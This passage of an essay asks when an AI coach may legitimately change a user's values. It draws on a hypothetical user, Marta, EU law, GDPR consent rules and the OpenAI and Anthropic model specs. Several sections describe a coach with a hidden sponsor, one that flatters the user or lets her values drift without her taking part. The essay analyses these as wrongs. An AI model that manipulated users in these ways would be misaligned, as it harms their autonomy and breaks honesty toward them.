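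### What makes a change of values legitimate

Consent is only one way to decide whether an AI system may change someone's values. Another is to judge how the change came about, rather than whether the new values are better, since the change has altered the person's standard for judging that. On this procedural account, a change is more legitimate the more actively the person takes part in it and the more able they are to slow, stop or redirect it.

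Marta does well on both counts if she suspects that forgiveness has a value she can't yet fully appreciate, tries to discover it, and can change course at any point. Someone drilled in forgiveness by a cult does badly on both. Someone whose video feed gradually fills up with talks about forgiveness falls in between. The account also explains what is wrong with the drift in Marta's attitude to promises, since she took no active part in it.

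However, some acceptable changes can't be stopped halfway. An addict might reasonably choose a single treatment under anaesthetic to end his craving. Other changes seem wrong even though the person could stop at any point. Suppose someone offers a man a large sum for each pill he takes, and each pill makes him slightly more callous. He chooses every pill freely, but after each one he minds his callousness less. Being able to stop protects him only if he would still want to stop once the change had gone too far.

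*Constructive Alignment* places the burden on the system. Besides limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, it proposes four other constraints:

- The system should not create lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants, their goals and their deeper values.
- The person should still endorse the course of events when they look back on it.
- The system should not make people more mistaken about the facts on which their preferences depend.
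- The less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The second constraint is weak by itself because it uses the preferences the person has at the end. A coach could satisfy it by making Marta approve of whatever it had done. The limit on total influence helps prevent this, but her distance from where she would otherwise have been is counted again at every step. Marta asked for a lasting change, but if each step is a week, becoming one point more forgiving and staying that way uses up 52 points of the allowance in a year.

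The remedy is to choose a more suitable comparison. For education, *Constructive Alignment* suggests a human tutor, so Marta's coach could be compared with a good human coach. But then someone has to decide what a good coach would have done. A stricter rule, from Carroll and colleagues, avoids that decision by permitting only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences involved. *Constructive Alignment* objects that this rule would often recommend doing nothing. The rule would probably forbid Marta's programme, since her bitter self and her forgiving self may disagree about whether it was an improvement.

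#### Whether neutrality is possible

The company could reply that its influence on Marta needs no special justification. Her parents, friends and employers have all shaped her attitude to forgiveness, and people routinely take on the values of groups they join. *Constructive Alignment* likewise holds that no system that structures people's interactions is neutral. Even a coach that never mentioned forgiveness might affect how long she stayed angry.

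This is a good objection to any rule that forbids an AI system from having any influence, but it doesn't make every influence equally acceptable. A judge's upbringing affects her rulings, but she can still refuse a bribe. If the company can't be neutral, it has more reason to tell Marta which way its coach leans.

### What European law requires

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that manipulate people. As DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, breaks down the ban, it covers systems that:

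1. use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques,
2. have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and
3. appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.

The ban also applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) treat lawful persuasion as outside the ban, along with manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

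A warning doesn't necessarily make a subliminal technique lawful. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even when people know a technique is subliminal, if they can't resist it. The Act still allows lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy with the patient's explicit consent.

The ban might apply to the hidden sponsor if the coach deceived Marta into dropping a claim for a year's unpaid wages. It would be much harder to apply if she only came to think more kindly of her boss. It would be harder still to apply to the drift in her attitude to promises, because the coach may not have distorted any particular decision. The company could therefore wrong her without breaking this law.

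The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has more detailed rules about consent, though they concern the use of personal data. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. It is not free if refusing would leave the person worse off. Regulators must also give particular weight to whether a company has made a service conditional on a use of data that the service doesn't need. If Marta validly consents to the company analysing her diary to personalise the coach, she hasn't agreed to let the company decide what she should come to value.

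The dispute over "consent or pay" is about when people are free to refuse. In November 2023, Meta began asking European users of Facebook and Instagram either to consent to personalised advertising or to pay a monthly fee. In 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said that large platforms will usually fail to get valid consent if they offer only these two options. It urged them to consider a free alternative without behavioural advertising. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over the arrangement under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act. Meta contested the decision but later committed to offering a version with less personalised advertising.

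On Wertheimer's account, Meta could say that it made no threat because it owed nobody a free social network. European regulators consider what the user loses by refusing as well as what the company owes, and someone who leaves Facebook may lose contact with friends. By the same reasoning, Marta might not be free to refuse the forgiveness programme even if the company let her take her diary with her.

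### What the developers promise

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced the company's first public rules for its models, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The later *Sharing the latest Model Spec* instead says that models should help users make their own decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. The newer wording suits Marta's case better because she wants the coach to change her mind.

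In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, and says it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue. Only an explicit instruction can override the default of objectivity, which OpenAI says keeps the change transparent. But if an operator gives the instruction, the change may be transparent only to the operator.

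OpenAI asks less of other companies that build on its models. Its *Model Spec* (2025) encourages them to follow the same principles but requires only what OpenAI's usage policies demand, and notes that users can always turn to OpenAI's own products. That option is little help to Marta if she doesn't know that her coach has a sponsor. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, a developer may not present an AI as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, and may lose access to OpenAI's models for breaking OpenAI's policies. OpenAI can't enforce this rule until someone discovers the agenda.

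Anthropic tells Claude not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, and counts reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. It also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. This test is useful for a coach that has started to flatter Marta, but the coach can't use it to discover a sponsor that the operator never mentioned. What Marta would endorse on reflection is also a less reliable guide once the coach has changed the values she reflects with. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents intend.

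### What one person's consent cannot cover

Suppose the company makes its offer openly, and millions of people accept it and become more forgiving. Suppose also that a labour inspectorate investigates an employer only after 20 complaints in a year. At one firm, 30 people would have complained, but 12 of them use the coach and decide to let the matter go. The inspectorate receives 18 complaints and does not investigate. The 12 may all have given valid consent and be happier as a result. But the 18 who complained miss out on an investigation, as do colleagues who never heard of the coach.

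The company didn't need those colleagues' consent in the way it needed Marta's, because it did nothing to their minds. But the harm to them still counts against the programme, despite Marta's agreement.

Values across society could also become less diverse if millions of people consulted the same coach. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made the work as a whole less diverse. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries said they wanted from AI. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most of the other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of people. The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers who wrote only a few sentences each, so their answers probably reflect whatever came to mind first. Even so, a single idea of forgiveness is unlikely to suit them all.

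A popular preacher can also make many people more forgiving without asking anyone else's permission, but critics can listen to the sermons and answer them. Marta's conversations with the coach are private, so nobody outside the company can see that millions of other conversations encourage the same change. The company could regularly publish measurements of how its users' values are shifting, so that people who don't use the coach could debate those shifts.

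*Constructive Alignment* proposes stricter requirements for systems that have more influence. Legislators could apply this by requiring independent checks on any coach with more than a million users, or by limiting the changes it may promote. They would have a better claim than the company to decide what risks everyone else should bear. But a majority can't waive Marta's right over her own mind, so the company would still have to ask her even if legislators approved the programme.
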